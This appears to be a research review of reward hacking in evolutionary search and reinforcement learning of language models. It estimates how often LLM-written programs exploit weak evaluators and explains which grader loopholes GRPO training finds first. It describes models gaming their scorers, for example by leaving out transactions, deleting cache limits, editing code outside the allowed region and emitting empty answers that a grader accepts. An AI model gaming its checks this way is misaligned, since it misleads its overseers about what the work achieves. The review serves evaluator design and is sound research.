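A larger population gives a more accurate estimate of the smoothed score without changing the score itself, since population size does not appear in its formula. This makes a lucky jump to a narrow exploit less likely and a steady climb to a broad one more reliable. Raising the noise σ, by contrast, changes which peak has the highest smoothed score.

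An evolution strategy can improve a model even when none of the candidates score better than the current model. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles and an arithmetic game called Countdown, using 30 noisy copies of the model per step. For much of the training, nearly every copy scored worse than the current model, yet the model kept improving. The noise lowered the copies' scores by different amounts, and those differences still showed which directions were good.

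Dailey and colleagues also tried updating toward only the best of the 30 copies, with the step scaled down to the size of a normal update. This made progress, but less than averaging did. In their simplified model, where the score changes linearly, averaging n copies leaves the useful part of the update unchanged and shrinks the random part in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the random part takes four times as many copies.

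In a search like this, the current solution can drift toward a broad exploit before any copy has it, because copies closer to the exploit score slightly better than the others. Even if a copy has a narrow exploit, it may barely affect the next step.

### Three runs of Q\*bert

Chrabaszcz and colleagues found the Q\*bert bug using the canonical version, with 798 copies per step and 50 parents. They also trained three networks on the game with their reimplementation of the rank-averaging version, again with 798 copies. Those networks averaged 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300 points, so none of them was exploiting the bug.

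Three runs of each version are too few to show that dilution caused the difference, even though a lone find had a weight of 8.2 percent in one version and about 0.1 percent in the other. If exactly one of six runs finds a bug for reasons unrelated to the version, that run will be in the canonical group half the time. One success in three runs is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 91 percent, and no successes in three runs with a rate of up to 71 percent.

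The three canonical runs show that an evolution strategy with 798 copies can find the bug and still have it at the end of training. They can't show the effect of population size, because every run used the same number of copies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues varied the number of parents from 10 to 400 and found that the best number differed from game to game. By the formula above, the best copy's weight falls from 28 percent with 10 parents to 1.5 percent with 400, so their runs would serve as a natural experiment on dilution if someone counted the exploits.

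Averaging also does not guarantee a reliable exploit, since the final network scored low in 22 of 30 replays. Smoothing favors networks that tolerate changes to their weights, but the replays used the same weights and varied only the start of the game. An exploit this unreliable can still persist. If the copies around that network triggered the bug as often as the network did, about 213 of the 798 would do so in each step, more than enough to fill all 50 parent places.

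### Fine-tuning language models

Researchers have since used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models with surprisingly small populations. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used a population of 30 for models with up to 8 billion parameters, whereas earlier work had often used 10,000 or more for networks with a few million parameters or fewer.

One of their experiments compared reward hacking under evolutionary search and reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For the prompt "3+5=", any single character earned full marks, so the exploit scored the same as the intended answer.

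The reinforcement learning method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers from one model and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With little or no penalty for moving away from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. The evolution strategy had no such penalty, yet its models produced no nonsense and their rewards were about as high.

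Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GRPO makes a random choice at every token, which gives it many chances to find a single hacking symbol, while the evolution strategy adds noise only to the weights and then generates each answer deterministically. The second is that an isolated hack usually has no high-scoring solutions near it, so a method that optimizes the average score across a neighborhood will miss it.

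The experiment was small, with two training prompts, one model and four random seeds per setting. The evolution strategy had 12 runs across three noise levels. None produced a hack, but that is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 22 percent. The population was always 30, so the experiment compares two methods but does not test whether 300 copies would hack more or less.

Commenters on a LessWrong post about the paper, *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, doubted the second explanation. One saw no reason why hacks in general should be more sensitive to weight changes than honest solutions. Another pointed out that if one copy in 1,000 found a hack worth 100 points and the rest scored 1, the model would move toward the hack more than toward anything else. With z-scores, that copy would score about 32 and the others about −0.03, so the commenter is right about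 a single step. Whether the hack persists over later steps depends on how many nearby weight settings also score well.

Some evidence suggests that hacks sit on narrow peaks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the learned reward is a more accurate guide to what people want where it is flat, so that small changes to the weights barely affect it. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites research that links hacking to sharp optima, but attributes hacking more to updates that stray from the model's usual direction of learning. Both papers concern gradient-based training, so they support the neighborhood argument's premise but don't test it on evolution strategies. The premise also seems less plausible for simple hacks such as returning an empty list,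 which many different programs can do.

Other studies varied the population but measured how well the models performed, which does not show how often they hacked:

- Sarkar and colleagues used populations from 2 to 1,048,576 to train a small language model from scratch, and found that this kind of training needs large populations.
- Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that larger models need fewer copies for effective fine-tuning.
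- Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that one copy can be enough when the reward is a graded measure of prediction error, while a right-or-wrong reward often takes about 30. They attribute most of the gap to the design and normalization of the reward.

Dilution also depends on the form of the reward. When 29 of 30 copies fail and score zero, only the remaining copy gives the update a direction. If that copy succeeded through an exploit, the whole update points toward the exploit, and averaging does not dilute it. With a graded reward, the other 29 scores also differ and can move the model in other directions.

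Ba and colleagues also found that evolution strategies preserve a wider range of correct answers than GRPO does. In one set of 18 comparisons, the GRPO-trained model did worse than the original model 15 times when each had 16 or 32 attempts per problem. A method that narrows a model's answers less might be slower to settle on a hack, but Ba and colleagues did not test this.

Training that leads to less hacking could still have other side effects. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolution strategies change more of a model's weights than GRPO and make it forget more of its earlier abilities. Ba and colleagues dispute that the weight changes explain the forgetting. In their experiments, most of the changes had little effect, and they attribute the forgetting to overfitting on small training sets.

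## How rare are exploits in real evolutionary searches?

Exploits are often not rare at all. In program repair, wrong patches that pass every test usually far outnumber correct ones. When a language model writes the candidates, published counts imply sampling rates from about one candidate in six to one in 10,000 or lower. The rate depends on the model, on what it may edit and on what the scoring program checks. (The rates and other worked numbers in this section are original calculations from published counts.)

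### Wrong patches in program repair

Program repair systems such as GenProg generate many small patches for a faulty program and accept one that passes a set of tests. A patch that passes without fixing the fault is an exploit, like the sorting program that returned an empty list.

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined the patches that two patch-generation systems, SPR and Prophet, could generate for 69 real defects in eight open-source applications. They used 16 configurations for each defect, varying how many program statements the systems could change and what kinds of change they could make, which gave 1,104 search spaces. Many were too large to search completely, so Long and Rinard counted the passing patches among those the systems could test in 12 hours.

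For 45 of the 69 defects, no search space contained a correct patch, and for 15 of the other 24, no space contained more than one. Wrong patches that passed every test were typically hundreds to a thousand times more common than correct ones, but only tens of times more common in PHP. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which had about ten times as many tests as any other application's, but PHP is only one application, so there could be other causes.

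These ratios compare wrong patches with correct ones, not with all candidates, so they do not give the sampling rate r. But they largely determine what a search returns, because all passing patches score the same. If a search tests patches in random order, the first passing patch it finds is correct about 0.2 percent of the time when there are 500 wrong patches for each correct one, and about 3 percent of the time when there are 30. A larger population does not change these figures, and the same is true for any exploit that ties with the intended solution.

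The order in which a system tries its patches matters much more. According to Long and Rinard, earlier work had found GenProg's search no better than random, and GenProg correctly repaired only one of the 69 defects. Prophet used the same tests but reached correct patches sooner because it ranks patches by features learned from successful human repairs. Its standard search space contained a correct patch for 19 defects, and for 15 of them the first patch to pass the tests was correct.

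Long and Rinard also enlarged the search spaces. The larger spaces contained correct patches for more defects, yet SPR and Prophet often repaired fewer defects. The extra candidates took time to test, and some were wrong patches that passed the tests before the correct one did. Enlarging the search space, unlike enlarging the population, changes which candidates the system can generate and therefore the sampling rates.

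A literature search found no later count on this scale. Newer repair systems use language models instead of hand-written edits, but the incentive can be much the same. *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (2026) describes a system that evolves a population of patches, ranks them mainly by the share of tests they pass, and breaks remaining ties in favor of shorter code. The tie-break could favor patches that simply delete functionality, as Long and Rinard report most patches from GenProg and similar systems did.

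### When a language model writes the candidates

A random change to a program usually breaks it, but a language model can write working code intended to score highly. The length of an exploit in bits or characters is therefore a poor guide to how often a search that uses a language model will produce it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and its open-source imitation OpenEvolve work in roughly the same way. In each iteration, the system picks a stored program as a parent and shows it to a language model, often with a few other good programs. The model writes a new version, which the system scores and may store.

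The largest set of counts comes from Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They analyzed 600 runs of 200 iterations each, using the model gpt-5-mini on five tasks with three search strategies (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve), with 40 random seeds for each combination of task and strategy. They also checked whether the best programs had actually performed their assigned tasks.

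Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The most extreme exploit was in transaction scheduling, where a program must order database transactions to finish quickly. The score is 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time the schedule takes. The scorer checked for repeated transactions but not for missing ones. The winning program scheduled one transaction from each of three workloads and left out the other 297. Its makespan was 46, for a score of 21,277, while the best program that scheduled every transaction scored 4,386.

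In the worst run on this task, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. Most of those candidates probably descended from earlier exploits, so counting the runs that found the exploit gives a better estimate of its sampling rate than counting candidates does.

### Estimating the sampling rate

If each of a run's 200 candidates has the same chance r of being the exploit, the share of runs that find it is 1 − (1 − r)^200. Setting this equal to the observed share and solving for r gives the estimates in the last column.

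| Task and exploit | Runs whose best program was the exploit | Implied sampling rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM (serving language models): answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | 1 in 990 |
| Transaction scheduling: leaves out transactions | 3 of 120 | 1 in 7,900 |
| Cloudcast (broadcasting data between clouds): sends nothing | 2 of 113 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Cloudcast: misreports its price | 2 of 113 | 1 in 11,000 |
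| Circle packing: none found | 0 of 120 | under 1 in 8,000 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem: none found | 0 of 120 | under 1 in 8,000 |

The last two rows give 95 percent upper limits. Both rows are for geometry problems whose scorers validate the output themselves, so the true rate for this kind of exploit may be zero.

The other estimates are rough too. Three successes in 120 runs are consistent with any rate from about one in 38,000 to one in 2,700. The counts also leave out exploits that appeared during a run but scored below its best program, so the true rates may be higher. This omission matters less for the extreme transaction exploit, because an ordinary program would rarely beat a score about five times the honest best.

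By these estimates, the PRISM exploit is about as rare as a ten-bit pattern in a random string, and the transaction exploit is about as rare as a 13-bit one. Under the supply formula, a search needs about 3,000 independent candidates for a 95 percent chance of including the PRISM exploit, and about 24,000 for the transaction exploit. Populations of that size are common in genetic programming but would take a lot of compute here, because a candidate in these runs used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the task and strategy.

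The rate of finding an exploit probably also changes during a run. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the 40 AdaEvolve runs found the extreme transaction exploit. AdaEvolve's expected best score on this task peaked at 40 iterations, which suggests that both runs had found the exploit by then, a fifth of the way through. If the rate were constant, both would find it that early only about 4 percent of the time. Two runs are too few to show that the rate falls, but it might fall because later parents are already elaborate schedulers, which the model is less likely to replace with something trivial.

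The strategies also differed. All 40 EvoX winners scheduled every transaction, leaving one OpenEvolve run among the three in the table. Its best program was less extreme, dropping about 45 of the 100 transactions in one workload and completing the other two workloads, for a score of 4,973. Someone who saw only that score could easily mistake it for a modest improvement.

As a baseline, Oved and colleagues also asked the model for 8,000 independent programs per task, giving it only the task description. None of these can have used the extreme transaction exploit, because AdaEvolve's unaudited result was about five times as high as the baseline's best. But 8,000 programs are too few to show that evolution is better at finding exploits. Two of 120 evolutionary runs found the extreme version, which implies a rate of about one in 12,000 programs. At that rate, 8,000 independent programs would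 include no example of it about half the time.

### Two failures from one missing slice

Some exploits are only a few characters away from a legitimate program. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for ways to save memory in language models. As a model processes a prompt, it stores information about every token in the KV cache. The evolved program had to choose which entries to discard, ideally without making the model's answers worse.

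The program was supposed to discard 88 percent of the cache by ranking the entries and using `[-k:]` to keep only the top k. In two of four runs of 500 iterations, the language model rewrote that line without `[-k:]`, so the program kept every entry. On the full benchmark, the program scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 of a model with no compression. The evaluator measured the quality of the answers but did not check how many entries the program kept. With `[-k:]` restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

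The second failure came in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073, the best program was legitimate and scored 90.7 in the search's own evaluation. At iteration 1,264, a new best program scored 95.6. It had dropped the same piece of code, this time from a function marked off-limits by comments in the file.

Two of the four 500-candidate runs found an exploit, which implies a rate of about one exploit per 720 candidates, but the data are compatible with anything from about one in 7,000 to one in 190. Anyone who had stopped the long run after 1,200 iterations would have seen a winner that did not exploit the evaluator and might have concluded that the evaluator was sound.

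Every parent that contained the line was one small edit away from this exploit, with no fitness valley to cross, so the search only had to keep making edits until one removed the right characters.

### How the generator changes the rate

The exploit rate on the same task can be very different when another system writes the candidates. Oved and colleagues found no exploits among their circle-packing winners. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) found many on a circle-packing task where a program must fit 26 circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii.

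The system, Vesper, uses coding agents that can read files, run code and fix their mistakes before submitting a candidate. A second agent inspects the candidate's code and rejects it if it appears to exploit the scoring. The table shows averages over two runs for each setting, all with the same token budget.

| Model writing the candidates | Can read records of past attempts | Candidates per run | Flagged as exploits |
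| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 338 | 7.8% |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 87 | 0% |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 101 | 0% |

These percentages are closer to r than most other published figures, because rejected candidates could not become parents and multiply. They still depend on the inspecting agent, which ran on the smaller model and may have missed exploits or flagged legitimate programs. There were only two runs per setting, so the gap between 16.6 and 7.8 percent may be due to chance. The gap between the models is harder to attribute to chance, because the smaller model produced about 376 candidates in total without a flagged exploit, which puts its rate below about 0.8 percent if the candidates were independent.

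When Ishibashi and colleagues switched off the inspection, the larger model's best scores exceeded 10 billion. The best honest score was about 2.636.

The model alone doesn't explain this. Ishibashi and colleagues also ran gpt-5.2-codex in OpenEvolve, which calls the model once per candidate and gives it no access to files. Those runs averaged 1,510 candidates, and their best score was an unremarkable 2.541. Vesper's agents work in a copy of a repository that contains both the algorithm and the evaluation code, so they may have had more ways to reach an absurd score.

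At a rate of 16.6 percent, a population of 25 candidates includes at least one exploit about 99 percent of the time, so increasing it to 250 makes almost no difference. At the transaction exploit's rate of one in 7,900, a population of 25 includes one about 0.3 percent of the time, and a population of 250 about 3 percent. The choice of generator can therefore matter much more than population size, within the range a designer is likely to consider.

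Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. But Poudel and colleagues recommend stronger models, because a model capable of reasoning is more likely to stay within limits that the software does not enforce. They used a fairly small model and did not test the recommendation. Both groups could be right about different exploits, since a weak model may delete necessary code by accident, while a strong one may be better at working out how to get an enormous score. A comparison on one task can't show which effect is larger.

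Oved and colleagues' data on a second model are also inconclusive. None of the 118 transaction-scheduling winners from gemini-2.5-flash was an exploit, compared with three of 120 from gpt-5-mini. If both models had the same exploit rate, all three exploits would fall in the gpt-5-mini group about one time in eight. But gemini-2.5-flash did produce exploits on Cloudcast, where three of its winners misreported their price.

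### Small edits and full rewrites

The edit format also affects which exploits a model can reach. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran several evolutionary systems on ten problems in computer systems research. They found that reward hacking was more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only small edits.

Their two examples show how the effect works, but not how large it is. In the PRISM task, a full rewrite let the model delete the variable that held the GPU memory limit. The program caught the error and carried on without a limit. In Cloudcast, the model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses paths through the network, but with full rewrites it also left out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90 percent.

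Restricting edits to part of the code can reduce the sampling rate to zero for exploits that require changes elsewhere, but it doesn't prevent exploits within that part. A scheduling function can return three transactions instead of 300 without access to any other code, so smaller edits would not have closed that loophole.

The restriction also works only if the software enforces it. Poudel and colleagues used small edits and marked the region that the model was allowed to change, but OpenEvolve did not reject edits outside the markers, and its default prompt did not mention the markers. The exploit at iteration 1,264 was an edit outside the marked region. They propose a fix of about ten lines that would make OpenEvolve reject such edits.

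### How the evaluator changes the rate

An exploit counts toward r only if the scoring program rewards it. The rate, called exposure, is therefore how often the generator writes the exploit multiplied by how often the scoring program accepts it. A designer can reduce either factor.

An exploit often works only because one check is missing. Poudel and colleagues fixed theirs by requiring the program to keep exactly the permitted number of cache entries. Cheng and colleagues ran a task about balancing work between parts of a language model called experts, and found a candidate that achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97 percent of the experts. They then required at least one copy of every expert. Checks like these reduce a known exploit's acceptance rate to zero, so it scores nothing at any population size.

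The timing of the check also matters. Oved and colleagues excluded most exploits after the runs had ended. By then, the exploit had filled the top of the archive in three transaction-scheduling runs, and they had to drop those runs from the audited comparison. Vesper rejects suspected exploits before they can become parents, so the search can continue from legitimate programs. But its inspections use tokens. The smaller model produced no flagged exploits, and its final scores were lower with inspection than without it.

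A search may find loopholes more easily if it can read the evaluator. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that several systems leave the scoring code readable, and that a search with access to fixed test cases can fit those cases instead of the task. Their system hides the evaluator and returns only a candidate's validity, score and summary measurements. They report that scores inflate when the coding agent also has autonomy over judging.

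But protecting the evaluator doesn't close every loophole. AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function, yet *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward hacking was a frequent problem for 11 mathematicians who set up more than 2,300 experiments over three months. One mathematician found that AlphaEvolve had defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant. An automated critic looked for known loopholes before each experiment. Bäuerle and colleagues considered it effective, but new exploits still commonly appeared during the search.

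The study does not give an exploit rate, but even a low rate can cause frequent trouble. An AlphaEvolve experiment can generate tens of thousands of programs. If each candidate has a one in 7,900 chance of being an exploit, the chance of at least one among 20,000 candidates is about 92 percent.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports unintentional reward hacking while using AlphaEvolve to design probes that monitor a language model. It recommends doing several runs, each longer and with more workers than the last, and tracking measurements that the search does not optimize. This should reveal common loopholes with little compute, but at a rate of one in 7,900, a trial of 500 candidates would miss the exploit about 94 percent of the time.

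### The missing experiment

The most direct test would vary population size, keep the evaluation budget fixed and count how many runs find a known exploit. A literature search found no such experiment for language-model search or older kinds of evolutionary search.

*Evolution or Illusion?* comes closest to answering this question. Oved and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed number of candidates between more runs and longer runs, to find the one with the highest expected score. For AdaEvolve on transaction scheduling, with a tenth of the full budget, the best division was 19 runs of 40 iterations. If both runs that found the exploit had found it by iteration 40, a random 19 of the 40 runs would include at least one of them 73 percent of the time. Four full-length runs use about as many candidates but include one only 19 percent of the time. The division that looked best for scheduling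 was therefore probably also the best for finding the exploit.

However, the nineteen separate runs did not share a population. In a single population of 760 candidates, the exploit would compete directly with every other program, and its descendants could spread through the whole population. The result shows that many short runs help find an exploit that can appear early, but it does not show how one large population would behave.

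Other studies vary population size but do not count exploits. *Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (2026) increased the population from 6 to 20 and found that most of the improvement in accuracy came by a size of 10. Every run had eight iterations, so the larger populations also used more tokens. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) found that a larger store of programs improved scores, especially with more computing time. Higher scores alone don't show whether a search found more exploits, because they could also come from better solutions. An exploit can even score highest, as on transaction scheduling, where the top-scoring program did almost none of the work.

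Poudel and colleagues list five runs of 500 iterations with a population size of 200, 400 or 600. One of the three runs at 400 found the exploit, as did the only run at 600, while the only run at 200 did not. These runs don't isolate the effect of population size, because other settings changed too, including the number of separate groups and the randomness of the model's output.

The population setting may have had no effect. In OpenEvolve, population size is the maximum number of programs stored, not the number scored in each generation. A run of 500 iterations that generates one candidate per iteration cannot fill a store of 600. In the longer run of 1,500 iterations, only about 12 percent of candidates passed the evaluator's quality thresholds and entered the store, which would be about 180 programs. A proper experiment would need a limit low enough to affect which programs survived.

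The experiment would also need an exploit that is neither too common nor too rare. Suppose a larger population doubled the share of runs that find the exploit. For the transaction exploit, which 2.5 percent of runs found, detecting the change with 80 percent probability would take about 900 runs at each population size. For the PRISM exploit, which 18 percent of runs found, it would take about 90 runs at each size. At the token use per run that Oved and colleagues measured for OpenEvolve on PRISM, those 180 runs would use about 590 million tokens. That is about a fifth of what their 600 runs used, so the experiment looks feasible.

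## Can the supply of rewarded samples predict which loophole is found?

In one controlled setting, the supply of rewarded samples can predict which loophole is found. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model by reinforcement learning and used two measurements made before training to predict which loophole it would exploit first. The predictions were correct in 21 of the 22 runs in which exploitation occurred.

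The model answered mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers. A second language model, the grader, compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 1 or 0. Some graders wrongly accept answers with no content, such as a lone `{` or the words "Thought process:". A model can therefore learn to earn the full reward without solving anything.

A grader's accuracy does not show whether a model will learn to exploit it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a grader to make it more accurate. A model trained against the fine-tuned grader learned to exploit it, while a model trained against the original, less accurate grader did not.

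### Exposure

In this experiment, exposure is the product of two rates that can be measured before training:

exposure = share of the model's answers that use the pattern × share of problems on which the grader accepts it

Lyu and colleagues trained with GRPO, sampling eight answers to each of 32 problems at every step, or 256 answers in all. Multiplying exposure by 256 therefore gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. For example, if 2.46 percent of a model's answers are a lone `{` and the grader accepts it on 69 percent of problems, the exposure is about 0.017, or 4.3 rewarded exploits per step. (The worked numbers in this section are original calculations unless a source is named.)

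The study covered 14 such patterns, including random characters, fake system messages and bare claims that the answer is correct. Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 answers to candidate problems matched a pattern, which would give fewer than 0.03 rewarded exploits per step even if a grader accepted all 19.

So before reinforcement learning, they deliberately raised the rates by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three versions of the model so that every pattern appeared once at each. This separated how often the model wrote a pattern from how readily a grader accepted it.

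The 36 main runs used seven graders:

- 24 runs combined four graders, hard or easy problems, and the three versions of the model.
- 9 runs tested three other graders on hard problems.
- 3 control runs used models fine-tuned without any of the patterns.

Ten more runs tested predictions recorded in advance. In four of them, a rule blocked one pattern, as if someone had patched the grader. The other six started from models seeded with only two patterns.

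### Which pattern came first

Lyu and colleagues tested the model regularly and measured the share of its answers that used a given pattern and were wrongly accepted. They counted the pattern as exploited once this share was at least five percentage points above its starting value in two tests in a row. At least one pattern was exploited in 12 of the 33 seeded main runs. The first exploited pattern had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and was the pattern the model wrote most often in only 2.

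Acceptance rate alone still predicted well whether a pattern would be exploited at all. Across the 24 runs with the first four graders, an exploited pattern had a higher acceptance rate than an unexploited one about 94 percent of the time, and a higher exposure about 97 percent of the time. Exposure had a larger advantage over acceptance rate in predicting which pattern would be exploited first.

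The six two-pattern runs tested this most directly because one pattern was more common and the other was more acceptable to the grader. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

| Pattern | Share of answers | Accepted by grader | Rewarded per step | Exploited first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims an advanced analysis | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| Claims that a proof exists | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
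| Lone `{` | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Claims that a proof exists | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

The more common pattern won in the first two pairs, and the more acceptable one won in the third. The other three runs had the same winners.

Exposure may also explain the puzzle that Huang and colleagues found. Their fine-tuned grader accepted `{` on 63 percent of problems, and the original accepted it on 13 percent. In the new runs on hard problems, all three models trained against the fine-tuned grader exploited it, but only one of the three trained against the original did. That model was the only one of those three for which a pattern started with at least 1.92 expected rewards per step.

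### How many rewarded samples it took

In the main runs, no pattern that started below 1.92 expected rewards per step was exploited. Above that level, the step at which exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to the expected rewards per step. The fitted equation puts the onset at about step 138 for two rewards per step and step 68 for four. The winning patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began.

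The threshold of 1.92 may partly reflect the length of the runs. Each lasted 300 steps, and the fitted equation puts the onset after step 300 for any pattern with fewer than about 0.94 expected rewards per step. The equation gives an onset after roughly 11,000 steps at the untrained model's natural rate, though that is a very long extrapolation. A longer run might still not reach the onset, because seeded patterns tend to become rarer during training when the grader seldom accepts them.

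None of the three control runs led to exploitation. In a separate check with another grader, only 5 of an unseeded model's 76,800 answers matched any pattern, and exploitation again did not occur.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also found large differences in when exploitation began. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a grader that gave a bonus for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight settings and never appeared in the other two, where they suspect the rewarded behavior was too rare.

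In the other six, exploitation tended to begin earlier when the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. Reinforcing good answers would then make the feature more common too, much as useless bits hitchhike with a good block in a genetic algorithm. This would raise the supply of exploits before the bonus itself had much effect.

### Why one copy was not enough

In the genetic-algorithm models, too, a search has to generate a pattern and selection has to favor it, but the models suggest that far fewer copies are needed. In the supply model, an average of three copies gives a 95 percent chance of at least one. Over 300 steps, that average would require only 0.01 rewarded exploits per step, about 1/190 of the lowest starting level of any pattern exploited in the main runs.

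The difference comes from what each search keeps. A genetic algorithm that always keeps its best candidate may need to find an exploit only once, if the exploit has the top score and scores are exact. GRPO discards all 256 answers after each step and keeps only a small change to the model's weights. Rewarding one `{` makes another slightly more likely, so the pattern becomes common only after many rewards.

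The reward was also capped at 1, so an exploit could never outscore a correct answer, let alone by a huge margin like the Q\*bert bug's.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO resembles natural selection when random sampling effects average out. Types of answer that score above average become more common, and the rest become rarer. In the paper's model, training can't create a type of answer that starts with zero probability, just as a genetic algorithm without mutation can't create a pattern missing from its first generation.

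In their model, when several types of answer earn the same reward, the one that starts out most common takes over. In the gambler's ruin model, by contrast, either of two equally good patterns can win, with a probability equal to its starting share. A loophole's initial frequency may therefore matter even more in GRPO than in a genetic algorithm.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

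All the exploitation occurred on problems that the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, patterns with up to 9.4 expected rewards per step were never exploited.

GRPO does not use the raw reward. It subtracts the average reward of the eight answers to the same problem and divides by their standard deviation. If the grader accepts a share a of the eight answers, each accepted answer receives an adjusted reward, called its advantage, of

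√(7(1 − a) / (8a))

If an exploit is the only one of eight answers that the grader accepts, its advantage is about 2.5. The advantage falls to about 0.5 if the grader accepts six of the answers, and to zero if it accepts all eight. Early in training, the vulnerable graders accepted about 20 percent of answers on hard problems and more than 60 percent on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

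Rejected exploits make the difference even larger, because their advantage is negative. If the grader accepts a pattern with probability f, its average advantage is roughly proportional to

(f − a) / √(a(1 − a))

Suppose a grader accepts `{` 63 percent of the time. If it accepts 21 percent of all answers, the pattern's average reward is about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and training strongly reinforces it. If it accepts 64 percent of all answers, the pattern's average reward is slightly below the mean, so training makes the pattern rarer. A large supply of rewarded exploits therefore doesn't lead training to reinforce them if ordinary answers earn rewards just as often.

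The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, which might have contributed to the difference in advantage. But the difference remained when Lyu and colleagues looked at problems from a single source.

### Why a second loophole can replace the first

Exposure predicts which pattern is exploited first, but not necessarily which one is exploited at the end of a run. In one run from the table, exploitation of `{` began at step 40 and exploitation of "Thought process:" at step 50. By the end, "Thought process:" had replaced `{`, even though it had started with only a third as many expected rewards as `{`.

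The same formula explains the reversal. At first, the grader accepted about 21 percent of answers, so both patterns did much better than average, and `{` received more rewards in total because it was more common. Once `{` made up most of the sampled answers, the average acceptance rate rose toward 69 percent, the rate at which the grader accepted `{`. That left `{` with almost no advantage over the average, while "Thought process:" still had one because the grader accepted it 86 percent of the time.

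A more acceptable pattern can replace the first one only if the model still samples it. In another run, the model had already stopped producing the more acceptable pattern, so the first one stayed.

In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the model had learned to exploit in an earlier run with the same starting model and grader. Exploitation of a different pattern then began only 10 and 20 steps later than exploitation of the original pattern had. When a grader has many loopholes, closing the most exposed one may not delay exploitation for long.

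### When exploits crowd out correct answers

The grader gave the same reward to correct answers and accepted exploits, so the reward alone did not favor either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the share of accepted answers that are exploits grows anyway. They call this the hacked share (h in the formulas below).

Their analysis divides answers into exploits (E), correct answers (C) and rejected answers (R). For each group, a vector v gives the change in the model's weights that would raise the logarithm of the group's total probability fastest. If the grader accepts every correct answer and training follows the exact gradient of the reward, the hacked share grows when

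(v_E − v_C) · (v_C − v_R) + h × ‖v_E − v_C‖² > 0

The first term, which can be positive or negative, measures whether an update that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct answers. The second term is never negative. For given vectors, it grows with the hacked share because exploits contribute more to the update when they are more common. Exploitation can therefore reinforce itself, although the vectors also change during training.

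In the simplest case, one problem has one answer of each type, and each answer has its own adjustable parameter. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2h, so the hacked share of accepted answers grows if it is above one half and shrinks if it is below.

The threshold can be much lower when answers share parameters. In one set of simulations by Moya and colleagues, the first term started at −1 and the second at 4h, which gives an initial threshold of 25 percent. When the hacked share started at 10 percent, correctness and reward rose together. When it started at 30 percent, correctness rose at first and then fell, and when it started at 50 percent, correctness fell throughout.

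They also trained a language model on a digit-replacement task with a grader that checked only the last two digits. The model's initial training examples contained equal numbers of exploits and correct answers. After reinforcement learning, the grader accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

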